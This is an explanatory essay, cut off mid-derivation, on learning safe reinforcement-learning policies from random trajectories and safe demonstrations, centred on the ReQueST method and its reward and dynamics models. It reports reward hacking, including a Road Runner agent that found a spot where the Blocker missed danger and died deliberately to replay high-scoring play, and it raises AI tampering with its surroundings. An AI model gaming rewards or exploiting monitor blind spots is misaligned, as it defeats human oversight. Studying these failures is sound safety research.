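# Learning safe policies from random trajectories and safe demonstrations when the unsafe states are unknown

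## The problem of learning about danger without entering it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program improves its behaviour by acting and observing what follows. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines it as the problem of learning behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. Errors are part of this method. A chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but a robot that works among people and breakable things cannot learn the same way.

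Researchers call this difficulty the safe exploration problem. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss. In the hardest version of the problem, the agent starts without knowing how its environment works or where the dangers are. One approach to this case is to let the mistakes happen in a learned simulation. Engineers record behaviour in the real environment, train a model on the recordings to predict what each action leads to, and use that model to generate behaviour that never took place. A person labels the generated behaviour, and engineers train a second model on the labels to distinguish behaviour the agent should seek from behaviour it should avoid.

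Without some other source of information about danger, an agent has to enter unsafe states to learn to avoid them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested a standard reinforcement learning agent in a simulated arena without walls, with a reward of 1 for each apple it ate and a penalty of 1 for each fall off the edge. Even in the best case, the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Raising the penalty to 5 or 10 did not help, because training then failed to converge.

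Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* why penalties cannot prevent a model-free agent's first accident. Such an agent learns which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict what the actions will do, so it has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the penalty. A hand-built simulator would make the early accidents harmless, but many real tasks have no simulator. Saunders and colleagues add that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

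### The basic terms

A small robot delivers parcels along a canal path. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including its position, heading, speed and whether the ground is wet. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action, and the *dynamics* are the rules that determine transitions. For example, a hard turn that is safe on dry stone may carry the robot over the edge when the stone is wet. The *reward* is a number that scores each transition, positive for delivering a parcel and strongly negative for falling into the canal. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as those in one morning's round.

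The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, and the discount $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

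There is also an *initial-state distribution*, which gives the probability of each starting state. It matters a good deal for safety. If the robot always starts from a depot on the side away from the water, it may complete hundreds of rounds without coming near the edge, then reach it immediately when someone starts it from the other side. This difference between training and later use is an example of *distribution shift*.

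An *unsafe state* is a state the agent must not enter, such as being in the canal. A *near-unsafe state* is still safe but close to an unsafe one, such as having a wheel at the canal's edge. Some tasks have almost no near-unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous.

For most practical tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so researchers use a *reward model* instead. This is a neural network, usually written $\hat{R}$, that predicts how a person would score a state or transition. It is trained by supervised learning, in which a person labels examples and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. The labels can take several forms. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*,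 use the categories good, neutral and unsafe, each with a fixed reward. Rahtz and colleagues had people draw a curve over a video clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. Whatever form the labels take, the network also produces predictions for states unlike any that the person has labelled, and these may be badly wrong. An agent that maximises predicted reward will tend towards states where the prediction is too high, which researchers call reward hacking.

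*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a way of choosing actions once a reward model and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, are available. It came out of process engineering, where operators of chemical plants and oil refineries use it. From the current state, the controller considers many possible sequences of actions, runs each through the dynamics model, and adds up the predicted rewards. Leaving out the discount, it looks for

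$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_H} \sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat{R}(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat{s}_0$ is the current state, each later $\hat{s}_t$ is a prediction, and $H$ is the planning horizon. The controller carries out only the first part of the best sequence, observes where it has ended up, and plans again. Rahtz and colleagues, for example, compared 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and then replanned. MPC can steer away from an unsafe state that the agent has never visited, provided that the dynamics model predicts the state and the reward model gives it a low score. If either model fails, the danger is missing from the sum.

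### What the agent knows and what the person knows

In Reddy and colleagues' formulation, the agent starts without knowing the dynamics, the initial-state distribution, the reward function or the location of the unsafe states. It will later work in an environment with the same dynamics but possibly different starting states. A person knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but the agent must limit how many questions it asks them. The setting has changed little since. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that there is no usable reward function and that the agent cannot freely gather experience. They do assume a stock of recorded trajectories without rewards, and a user who understands the environment reasonably well and can answer questions offline.

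Rahtz and colleagues require only that a human can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. Nobody has to list the unsafe states in advance or describe them in code. Recognising them is a modest demand when the agent is a robot beside a canal, but people will not be able to do it in every setting. Reddy and colleagues doubt that a user could judge an agent that manages a public transit system or a sequence of drug treatments, where the effects of a decision take a long time to appear. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future AI systems may tamper with their surroundings in ways that people cannot recognise as tampering.

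How long a person takes to answer a question depends on its form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors needed three to five seconds to say which of two short clips was better. In experiments by Rahtz and colleagues, it took about 90 seconds to draw a reward curve for a clip of 50 steps, which is less than a second of play. Reinforcement learning often takes millions of steps, so a person can label only a tiny part of what an agent might do, and it matters which part they are shown.

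### Random trajectories and safe demonstrations

The dynamics model needs recordings of behaviour before any of this can begin. The agent does not yet exist, so the recordings have to come from some other source, which makes them *off-policy data*.

A *random trajectory* comes from choosing actions at random. This requires no skill and can reach a wide variety of states, and Reddy and colleagues used such data to keep their experiments simple. But the agent acts in the real environment while the data is recorded, and nothing keeps it out of danger. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, an agent moving at random fell off the edge in about half of its 100 test episodes.

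Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a partial defence. The same dynamics model can serve any number of later tasks, so the harm from a fixed number of unsafe visits is spread over all of them. This is reasonable for dents and scratches, but not for the accidents that concern Saunders and colleagues, which are unacceptable under any circumstances, including at the start of training.

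Random behaviour can also fail to reach the danger. In a navigation task that Reddy and colleagues designed, the agent starts in one corner of a square and a trap lies towards the opposite corner. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches the trap.

A *safe demonstration* comes from a competent person or controller who avoids the unsafe states. The main expense is labour. Rahtz and colleagues hired 20 contractors for eight hours each and obtained about 15,000 trajectories. They asked the contractors to explore the arena thoroughly, not just eat the apples, because a dynamics model needs data with broad *coverage*, which means the data must include the states and actions that matter for the model's later use. The work was dull, and the quality of the trajectories varied. Some contractors spent whole trajectories nearly idle or walking in a straight line, and a few times contractors fell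 off the edge despite clear instructions not to.

Other tasks would be harder to record. Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people can fly a helicopter safely, and that ordinary exploratory flying would not reveal the dynamics of aerobatics. Recording does the least harm when people already do the work, because it adds no accidents.

Safe demonstrations also leave out information about danger. A careful operator of the canal robot leaves no recording of the robot in the water, and perhaps none of its last half-metre before the edge. A dynamics model trained only on these recordings has to extrapolate, and it might predict that the robot rolls across the water as if on solid ground. The person would then see a harmless clip and label it safe. The method can still work if the clips accurately show the robot approaching the edge and the person marks that approach as bad, but it then depends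 entirely on the near-unsafe states.

Reddy and colleagues mention recordings of past failures as another possible source. Kazantzidis and colleagues go further and say the data should include past failures or unsafe behaviour under controlled conditions, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. When the unsafe state is catastrophic, they treat the states close to it as the unsafe ones, so that engineers can record them under supervision. These substitutes have to resemble the real accident in the respects that matter, and a plastic cup falls much like a porcelain one but does not show what happens when porcelain hits stone.

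### Earlier answers

The oldest of the main alternatives is to have a designer specify the dangers as one or more costs. In the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, the agent maximises reward subject to limits on these costs. Later methods of this kind are designed to keep within the limits during training as well as afterwards. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle unknown dynamics by sampling a finite set of possible dynamics and enforcing the constraints on all of them together. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they have tested the method on robotic hardware. This goes a long way towards solving the problem of unknown dynamics, but someone still has to state the constraints. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that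 such methods also generally presuppose a well-defined reward.

Christiano and colleagues removed the need for a written reward in 2017. Their agent acts in its environment, a person compares pairs of clips from what it did, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The model assumes that the probability of preferring clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

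where $o$ stands for an observation, $a$ for an action and $\hat{r}$ for the predicted reward. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to fit the person's choices. People labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and 900 comparisons, under an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

The method assumes that the agent may act freely while it learns. Leike and Reddy object that a person can comment on an unsafe state only after the agent has visited it. Collecting all the comparisons early, while the agent is still in familiar states, does not solve this problem. When Christiano and colleagues tried it, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue as the agent's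 behaviour changes. This is a problem for dangerous tasks, because people must then give feedback on visits to states the agent should avoid.

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues placed a person between the agent and the environment. The person watched every frame of an Atari game, blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect and substituted a safe one, while the agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had defined simple dangers, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did worse. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot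 at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. It repeatedly went there to die, because dying at the right moment let it replay a high-scoring part of the level.

Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause appeared to be forgetting. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

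The scheme assumes that the environment runs slowly enough for a person to react, and it works best where a last-moment correction can still avert the accident. It also needs a great deal of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the time per observation, times the number of observations for each catastrophic one, times the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or roughly four hours. An agent that already avoided the danger most of the time would raise $\rho$ to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would then take 110 days to collect. A rarer danger makes the supervision more expensive, even though the agent is behaving better.

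Automation has since reduced part of this burden. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five physical tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator corrects the robot during training, the human intervention rate averaged 54%. Lin and colleagues reduced this to 0.77% by having automatic controllers make most of the corrections. They kept the human override as a safety backstop, so someone still has to be present to use it.

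As an alternative, Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good *world model*, a dynamics model for images or other rich observations, might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, having explored only safe regions. They note that chemists know to avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. Two years later, Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST, a method based on imagined behaviour, but it relied on recordings of random behaviour that was not necessarily safe. Chemists draw on long experience with related substances, whereas a learned simulator is limited to its recordings. This raises the question of what those recordings must contain for an agent to learn about real danger from imagined danger.

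## How recorded behaviour becomes a reward model and an agent

ReQueST is short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A *query* is a piece of behaviour that a person sees and labels, and ReQueST builds its queries with learned models so that the agent need not act them out. Reddy and colleagues set out the procedure in these steps:

1. Engineers record trajectories in the real environment and fit a model to them, which gives a likelihood $p_\phi(\tau)$ for any trajectory $\tau$.
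2. For each of four scores $J$, called *acquisition functions*, a computer searches for the imagined trajectory with the highest value of $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$.
3. A person labels every transition in these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels go into a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
4. The computer retrains the reward model on all of $\mathcal{D}$.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then starts work in the real environment, planning with MPC.

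In the experiments, $\mathcal{D}$ began with a small set of mediocre labelled demonstrations. The method doesn't use the real environment between the end of the recording and the agent's deployment, so accidents can only occur in step 1 or after step 5.

### How likely a trajectory is

The likelihood in step 1 is a product:

$$p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_0) \times p_\phi(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times p_\phi(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots \times p_\phi(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}),$$

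where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The first factor is the *initial-state model*, which gives the probability of starting in $s_0$, and the remaining factors come from the dynamics model. Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting $\phi$ until the recorded trajectories have as high a probability as possible. For a dynamics model that predicts one next state with a fixed Gaussian spread around it, this is the same as minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded next states.

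The product has no factor for the actions, so a trajectory in which the canal robot swerves for no reason is as likely as one in which it drives straight, provided that each ends where the dynamics model predicts. ReQueST can therefore generate reckless trajectories even if everyone in the recordings drove carefully. However, how accurately the model predicts where a swerve ends depends on how many real swerves the recordings contain.

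Images need an extra stage. One frame of the car racing game used by Reddy and colleagues has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and most settings of those numbers would look like static. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a frame into a short list of numbers called a latent code (32 numbers in this case), and a decoder, which redraws the frame from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original frame and the redrawn one. The autoencoder is called "variational" because the encoder gives each frame a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point, and training pulls all the clouds towards one bell curve centred on zero. This leaves few gaps between the clouds, so a code that belongs to no recorded frame will usually still decode into something recognisable. ReQueST needs this property because it searches among the codes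 for new situations.

The method for the racing game came from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, trained a VAE to compress the frames into codes, and then trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next code from the current code, the action and a memory of what came before. The memory is necessary because a single frame does not show how fast the car is going. The network outputs a mixture of Gaussians, five in Reddy and colleagues' version, which allows for distinct outcomes, such as the car gripping the road in a bend or spinning.

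The mix of behaviour in the recordings affects the result. *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) compares two models of this kind, each trained on 10,000 runs of the racing game. An agent that planned with a model trained only on random driving got round the track unsteadily. Replacing half of the random runs with expert ones improved its driving significantly. Since the number of runs was the same, the gain came from the mixture. The remaining random runs were still useful because they showed the consequences of driving badly.

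The initial-state model mattered less than its place in the formula suggests. Reddy and colleagues started every query in their navigation task from one fixed position. In the racing game, they tried to optimise the starting state along with the rest of the query, but the results would have been incomprehensible to people, so they used real recorded states instead. Rahtz and colleagues also started their imagined trajectories from recorded frames.

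### From labels to rewards

The reward model is a classifier. For each transition it gives a probability for each of the three labels, and the predicted reward is the average of three fixed numbers, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c, \qquad c \in \{\text{good}, \text{neutral}, \text{unsafe}\}.$$

The probability $p_\theta$ is the mean output of an *ensemble* of $m$ separate neural networks. Reddy and colleagues used four. All four train on the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights.

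Someone has to choose the numbers $R_c$, and the choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. Suppose the classifier gives a transition a probability of 0.6 of being good, 0.3 of being neutral and 0.1 of being unsafe. In the navigation task, where the agent had to avoid a trap, Reddy and colleagues set the rewards at 1, 0 and −10. The predicted reward is then

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.4,$$

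and an agent that could stay in a neutral state for a reward of 0 would do so. In the racing game they set the rewards at 10, 0 and −1, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. The same probabilities now give $6 + 0 - 0.1 = 5.9$, and the agent goes ahead. With the first set of numbers, a transition beats a neutral one only if it is more than ten times as likely to be good as to be unsafe. With the second set, it can be nearly ten times as likely to be unsafe as good and still come out ahead.

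The person's labels do not contain this information. Marking a transition unsafe does not specify how much reward would justify the risk, and a scratched wheel gets the same label as a robot destroyed by water. A penalty of −10 also does not rule out unsafe states, because the planner adds rewards over many steps. A plan that spends one step in an unsafe state and gains 11 extra steps in a good one has a net predicted reward of +1. Other forms of feedback carry more detail. Rahtz and colleagues replaced the three labels with reward sketches, the curves described earlier, and Kazantzidis and colleagues used comparisons between clips, giving more weight to preferences based on safety.

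### Which behaviour to show the person

In active learning, the algorithm selects the examples that people label. Most such algorithms pick from a pool of existing examples, but ReQueST makes up new ones, an older and less common technique called membership query synthesis. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) discusses how much this can reduce the number of labels needed. One example is finding a straight line that divides a plane into two classes. If the algorithm has to choose from a pool, the error falls only polynomially with the number of labels, so each halving of the error multiplies the number needed. If it can ask about any point, the error can fall exponentially, so each halving takes roughly a fixed number of extra labels. This result applies when the labels are correct, which assumes that people can tell what the made-up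 examples show.

Ideally, ReQueST would choose the trajectory whose label would most improve the final agent. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Calculating it would require predicting, for each possible label, how the reward model would change, which policy would be best under the new model, and how well that policy would perform in a deployment environment that is still unknown. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores, each intended to expose a different kind of error.

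**Disagreement.** The score $J_u$ is high where the networks in the ensemble contradict one another:

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{m\,|\tau|} \sum_{x \in \tau} \sum_{k=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k(x) \,\|\, \bar{p}(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a transition, $p_k(x)$ stands for the probabilities that network $k$ gives to the three labels, and $\bar{p}(x)$ is their average over the ensemble. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Take an ensemble of only two networks and the labels safe and unsafe. If both networks give a probability of 0.5 to each label, the score is 0. If one gives 0.9 to unsafe and the other gives 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but the score is 0.37. A label is worth more in the second case because it will prove one of the networks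 wrong. In the racing game, these queries showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down.

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are still the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models trained on human feedback. The members of an ensemble can converge on similar predictions as training goes on, a weakness that matters for safety. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) describes this problem and proposes resetting the worst members before each retraining. Four networks trained on the same labels can also make the same mistake where they have no labels, and $J_u$ is then low where a query would help.

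**Highest predicted reward.** Maximising the score $J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat{R}(s,a,s')$ is meant to catch reward hacking. It selects the behaviour with the highest reward under the current model, which a planner would also aim for if the agent were deployed now. If the clip shows the robot spinning in front of a parcel instead of delivering it, the person labels the spinning as neutral, and the next version of the reward model no longer favours it.

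**Lowest predicted reward.** The opposite function, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, finds the trajectories that the reward model rates worst. This helps supply unsafe examples, which are scarce because a competent demonstrator seldom enters an unsafe state. A classifier with few such examples learns the category badly. The person can also check whether the model gives low rewards to the right behaviour. For example, a robot that merely turns its back on the parcels should not receive the lowest predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues include $J_-$ because it helped in practice, and do not regard it as an approximation to the value of information.

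**Novelty.** The remaining score, $J_n$, ignores predicted rewards and favours states unlike those already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau) = -\operatorname*{avg}_{\tau' \in \mathcal{D}} \; \operatorname*{avg}_{s \in \tau,\, u \in \tau'} e^{-\|f(s) - f(u)\|},$$

where $f$ is the encoder and "avg" is an average, first over all pairs of states from the new trajectory and a labelled one, then over all labelled trajectories. Each pair of states contributes −1 if their codes are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The score is most useful early on, before the reward model has learned enough for its uncertainty to mean much. What counts as novel depends on what has come before. Most of the labelled racing clips showed a moving car, and the novelty queries showed a car standing still.

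All four scores can miss some dangers. Suppose the canal path has a patch of thin ice, and every network in the ensemble confidently classes it as neutral. The disagreement is then close to zero and the predicted reward is neither high nor low, so only the novelty score could still pick out the ice. But the VAE learned its codes by redrawing images, and a film of ice changes few pixels, so an icy path may have almost the same code as a dry one. The person would probably recognise the ice at once, but the queries are unlikely to show it.

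Rahtz and colleagues kept only the queries with the highest and lowest predicted reward, after a first round of imagined trajectories with random actions. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, dropped the separate search. Their planner draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, draws new ones close to these, and repeats. This produces varied imagined trajectories, from which a computer picks the pairs whose comparison should reveal most about the person's preferences. Dropping the search saves a good deal of computation. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce one 50-step query for the racing game, and the person has to wait during that time. But Liu and colleagues' planner searches only for high reward, so a clip of something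 terrible appears only if the random draws happen to include it.

### What λ controls

ReQueST finds each query by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{z_0, a_0, z_1, \ldots, z_T} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $z_t$ is the latent code of the state at step $t$. Because every part of this expression is differentiable, the computer can calculate how a small change in each code and action would affect the total, and adjust them all repeatedly in the direction that raises it.

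The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily a query is penalized for being implausible under the dynamics model. If the model is Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, a state at distance $d$ from the model's prediction adds a penalty of $\lambda d^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the trajectory depart further from the model's predictions to reach a higher $J$.

At $\lambda = 0$ the departure carries no penalty. The computer chooses every state freely, and successive states need not be physically connected. Engineers use the term collocation for the general approach of treating the states as variables and imposing the dynamics as a condition on them. The alternative is shooting, in which the computer chooses only the starting state and the actions, then runs the dynamics model forward to compute the later states. Reddy and colleagues write shooting as $\lambda = \infty$ for convenience, but it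 is a different way of setting up the search rather than a very large value of the constant.

Their navigation task shows how much this choice matters. The agent starts at (0, 0) in a unit square and moves at most 0.01 per step. Each query is a single transition. At $\lambda = 0$, it can lead from the starting corner to any point in the square, including the far corner 1.41 away, which the real agent would need at least 142 steps to reach. The person can therefore label a trap that no recorded trajectory has come near. With shooting and the same speed limit, a one-step query could only show states within 0.01 of the start. Reddy and colleagues say they designed the task as a check in which $\lambda = 0$ should perform best.

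Two features of the task make this freedom unusually effective. The state is a pair of coordinates, so every position in the square can be described, even if no one has visited it. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the dynamics model by hand instead of learning it. The model computes the next position as the current one plus the velocity, with a little noise. Once the reward model has learned where the trap is, the planner can correctly predict which movements lead into it.

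A robot that learns from camera images has neither advantage. At $\lambda = 0$ the search can choose any latent code, but a decoder trained on frames of a dry robot may have no code that produces a picture of a wet one. Even if the person labels a picture of the robot in the canal, the label helps only if the dynamics model later predicts such a picture when the robot heads for the edge. So for images, a search that leaves the recorded trajectories is still limited by the recorded data, because both the decoder and the dynamics model are learned from it. The search was even more restricted in the racing game. To make the queries comprehensible, Reddy and colleagues required each next state to be a weighted average of the five outcomes that the dynamics model proposed, and at $\lambda = 0$ the computer could choose only the weights.

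Shooting restricts the search further. In the racing game, a query at $\lambda = \infty$ starts from a recorded state and lasts 50 steps, so it can show only what the dynamics model predicts over those steps. This is enough to reach grass, which is never far from the road, but a query would miss a danger that is further away or that the model's predictions never reach.

One argument for a high $\lambda$ is that people have to understand the queries. Unintelligible queries were a problem long before ReQueST. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang trained a network to recognise handwritten characters by having people label images that the algorithm had generated. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters and did not look like any symbol. Choosing queries from pools of real examples became popular partly because it avoids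 this problem. Better image generators have reduced it but not removed it. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (Huijser and van Gemert, 2017), which Reddy and colleagues drew on, ten people looked at rows of generated images and marked where one class turned into the other. They were fairly consistent on digits, but saw no change in half of the rows from a dataset of shoes and bags.

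Reddy and colleagues did not have to face this problem directly because a program supplied all the labels in their experiments, according to the page for their published code, *ReQueST*. A program that checks whether coordinates lie inside a trap can label an impossible jump as easily as a real movement. But a person shown a car that is on the road in one frame and deep in the grass in the next might call it unsafe or take it for a fault in the video.

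### Satisfying the person, then planning

The loop has no numerical stopping rule. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the person stop when the best-rated clips look good, the worst-rated clips look bad, and the clips the ensemble disagrees about are hard for the person to judge too. If those last clips are still easy to judge, the reward model has something simple left to learn. Inspecting the clips also lets the person find faults in the reward model without the usual step of deploying an agent and watching what it does. But the person sees only the clips that the search finds, and those clips come from the same dynamics model that the agent will plan with, so an error in that model may look convincing.

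The deployed agent uses MPC as described earlier and replans after every action. When the dynamics model predicts several possible future states, the planner scores only their average. The horizon $H$ was 500 steps in the navigation task and 50 in the racing game. A danger beyond the horizon doesn't affect the plan until the agent gets closer, which may be too late for a heavy, fast agent to avoid it.

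Averaging the states before scoring them is convenient but can hide a risk. Suppose the canal robot is half a metre from the water on a wet path, and a turn has a 90% chance of leaving it in place and a 10% chance of sliding it two metres sideways into the canal. Its average position after the turn is 20 centimetres closer to the water but still on the path. The reward model rates that position as neutral, so the agent would take the turn even if both learned models were perfectly accurate. Scoring the two outcomes separately, with the rewards from the navigation task, would give $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1$, and the planner would look for another route.

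### Sharing the cost of random recordings

All this depends on the recordings from step 1, and an agent that acts at random in a dangerous place will have accidents. Reddy and colleagues defend this by arguing that the harm is spread over later tasks. If recording causes total harm $C$ and the model is then used for $K$ tasks, the harm per task is $C/K$, which falls as $K$ grows. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about the expense of collecting data, which engineers can spread over many users with different preferences.

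The technical premise has some theoretical support from research on reward-free exploration, in which an algorithm collects data before anyone has specified a reward. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples including a robot arm that has to learn dozens of tasks and a regulator who wants to check a system against several safety criteria after the data is in. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) proves that one dataset can be enough to find near-optimal policies for any number of rewards chosen later.

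Their algorithm collects data in a way that is less encouraging for safety. For every state and time step, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and trains a policy to get there. It then records trajectories from all of these policies. If one of the states is the bottom of the canal, the algorithm trains a policy for driving into the canal. Liu and colleagues face a milder form of the same conflict. They point out that random actions often explore too little, so they reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states in the real environment. Wider coverage increases $K$, because the model becomes useful for more tasks, but it also tends to increase $C$.

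The argument is still strong for harm that people can repair. Rahtz and colleagues' model-free agent fell off the arena more than 900 times in learning one task, and it would have fallen again in learning a new one. A shared model avoids repeating those falls for each task.

Sharing recordings across tasks does not justify the risk of collecting them when a single accident would end everything. If each recorded run has a chance $q$ of an irreparable accident, the chance of completing $N$ runs without one is $(1-q)^N$. For the 10,000 runs in Ha and Schmidhuber's recipe and a $q$ of one in 10,000, this is 37%. Sharing does help, since recording separately for ten tasks would reduce the chance to about one in 22,000. But the first set of recordings must be completed before any task can use it, and later reuse does not reduce the 63% chance of an accident during that first set. To finish the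 10,000 runs with 99% confidence, $q$ would have to be about one in a million. Nobody could establish that by testing, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without an accident.

Whether a loss is irreparable depends on who bears it. The owner of a thousand delivery robots can treat the loss of one in a canal as a business expense and spread it over later tasks. If a robot knocks a child into the water, the later tasks benefit other people, so dividing the harm by $K$ has no clear meaning.

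*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) observes that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in essence try everything. The guarantees usually require only that *regret*, the total amount by which the learner does worse than some competent reference, grow more slowly than time. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps can satisfy such a guarantee, because its average regret per step keeps falling. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead considers the product $\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$, where $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$. If one factor is zero, the whole product is zero, and no later success can raise it. The total regret then has to approach zero as the time span grows, which is far more demanding.

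Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn under ordinary conditions, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. If step 1 of ReQueST used this approach, a person would take the controls whenever the robot making the recordings reached an unfamiliar state. The recordings would contain random actions where these are harmless and competent actions everywhere else. They would be much safer to collect but, like safe demonstrations, would contain almost nothing about what happens in unsafe states.

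## What theory says the recorded data must cover

Recordings of careful driving leave out what happens in unsafe states, and how much this matters depends on what the agent has to predict. Coverage here involves four separate requirements. The recordings must include the kinds of *starting states* the agent will later face. If every recording of the canal robot begins at the depot, the initial-state model has no data from which to learn that the robot may also start on the footbridge. The recordings must also show the *transitions* that follow from every action the planner will consider, including bad ones, because the planner can reject a swerve only if the dynamics model predicts where the swerve ends. The reward model needs *labels* for the states whose rewards the planner adds up, and a thousand recordings of the path's edge do not help if the person never saw the edge in a query. Finally,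 the models must be accurate in the states that the *deployed agent visits*, which depend on the trained policy and so are unknown at the time of recording.

### From one-step errors to the risk of an accident

A dynamics model's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole trip. The usual measure of one-step error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a hard turn on wet stone makes the robot slide 10% of the time and the model predicts 3%, the distance is 0.07.

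Suppose this distance is at most $\epsilon$ in every state that a policy visits. Now imagine a real robot and a simulated one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. Their next-state distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$, so it is possible to pair up their random outcomes in such a way that both robots land in the same state with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. From there the same argument applies to the next step. The chance that the two robots have separated at any point in $H$ steps is therefore at most $\epsilon + \epsilon + \cdots + \epsilon = H\epsilon$. While they stay together, either both enter an unsafe state or neither does. This gives

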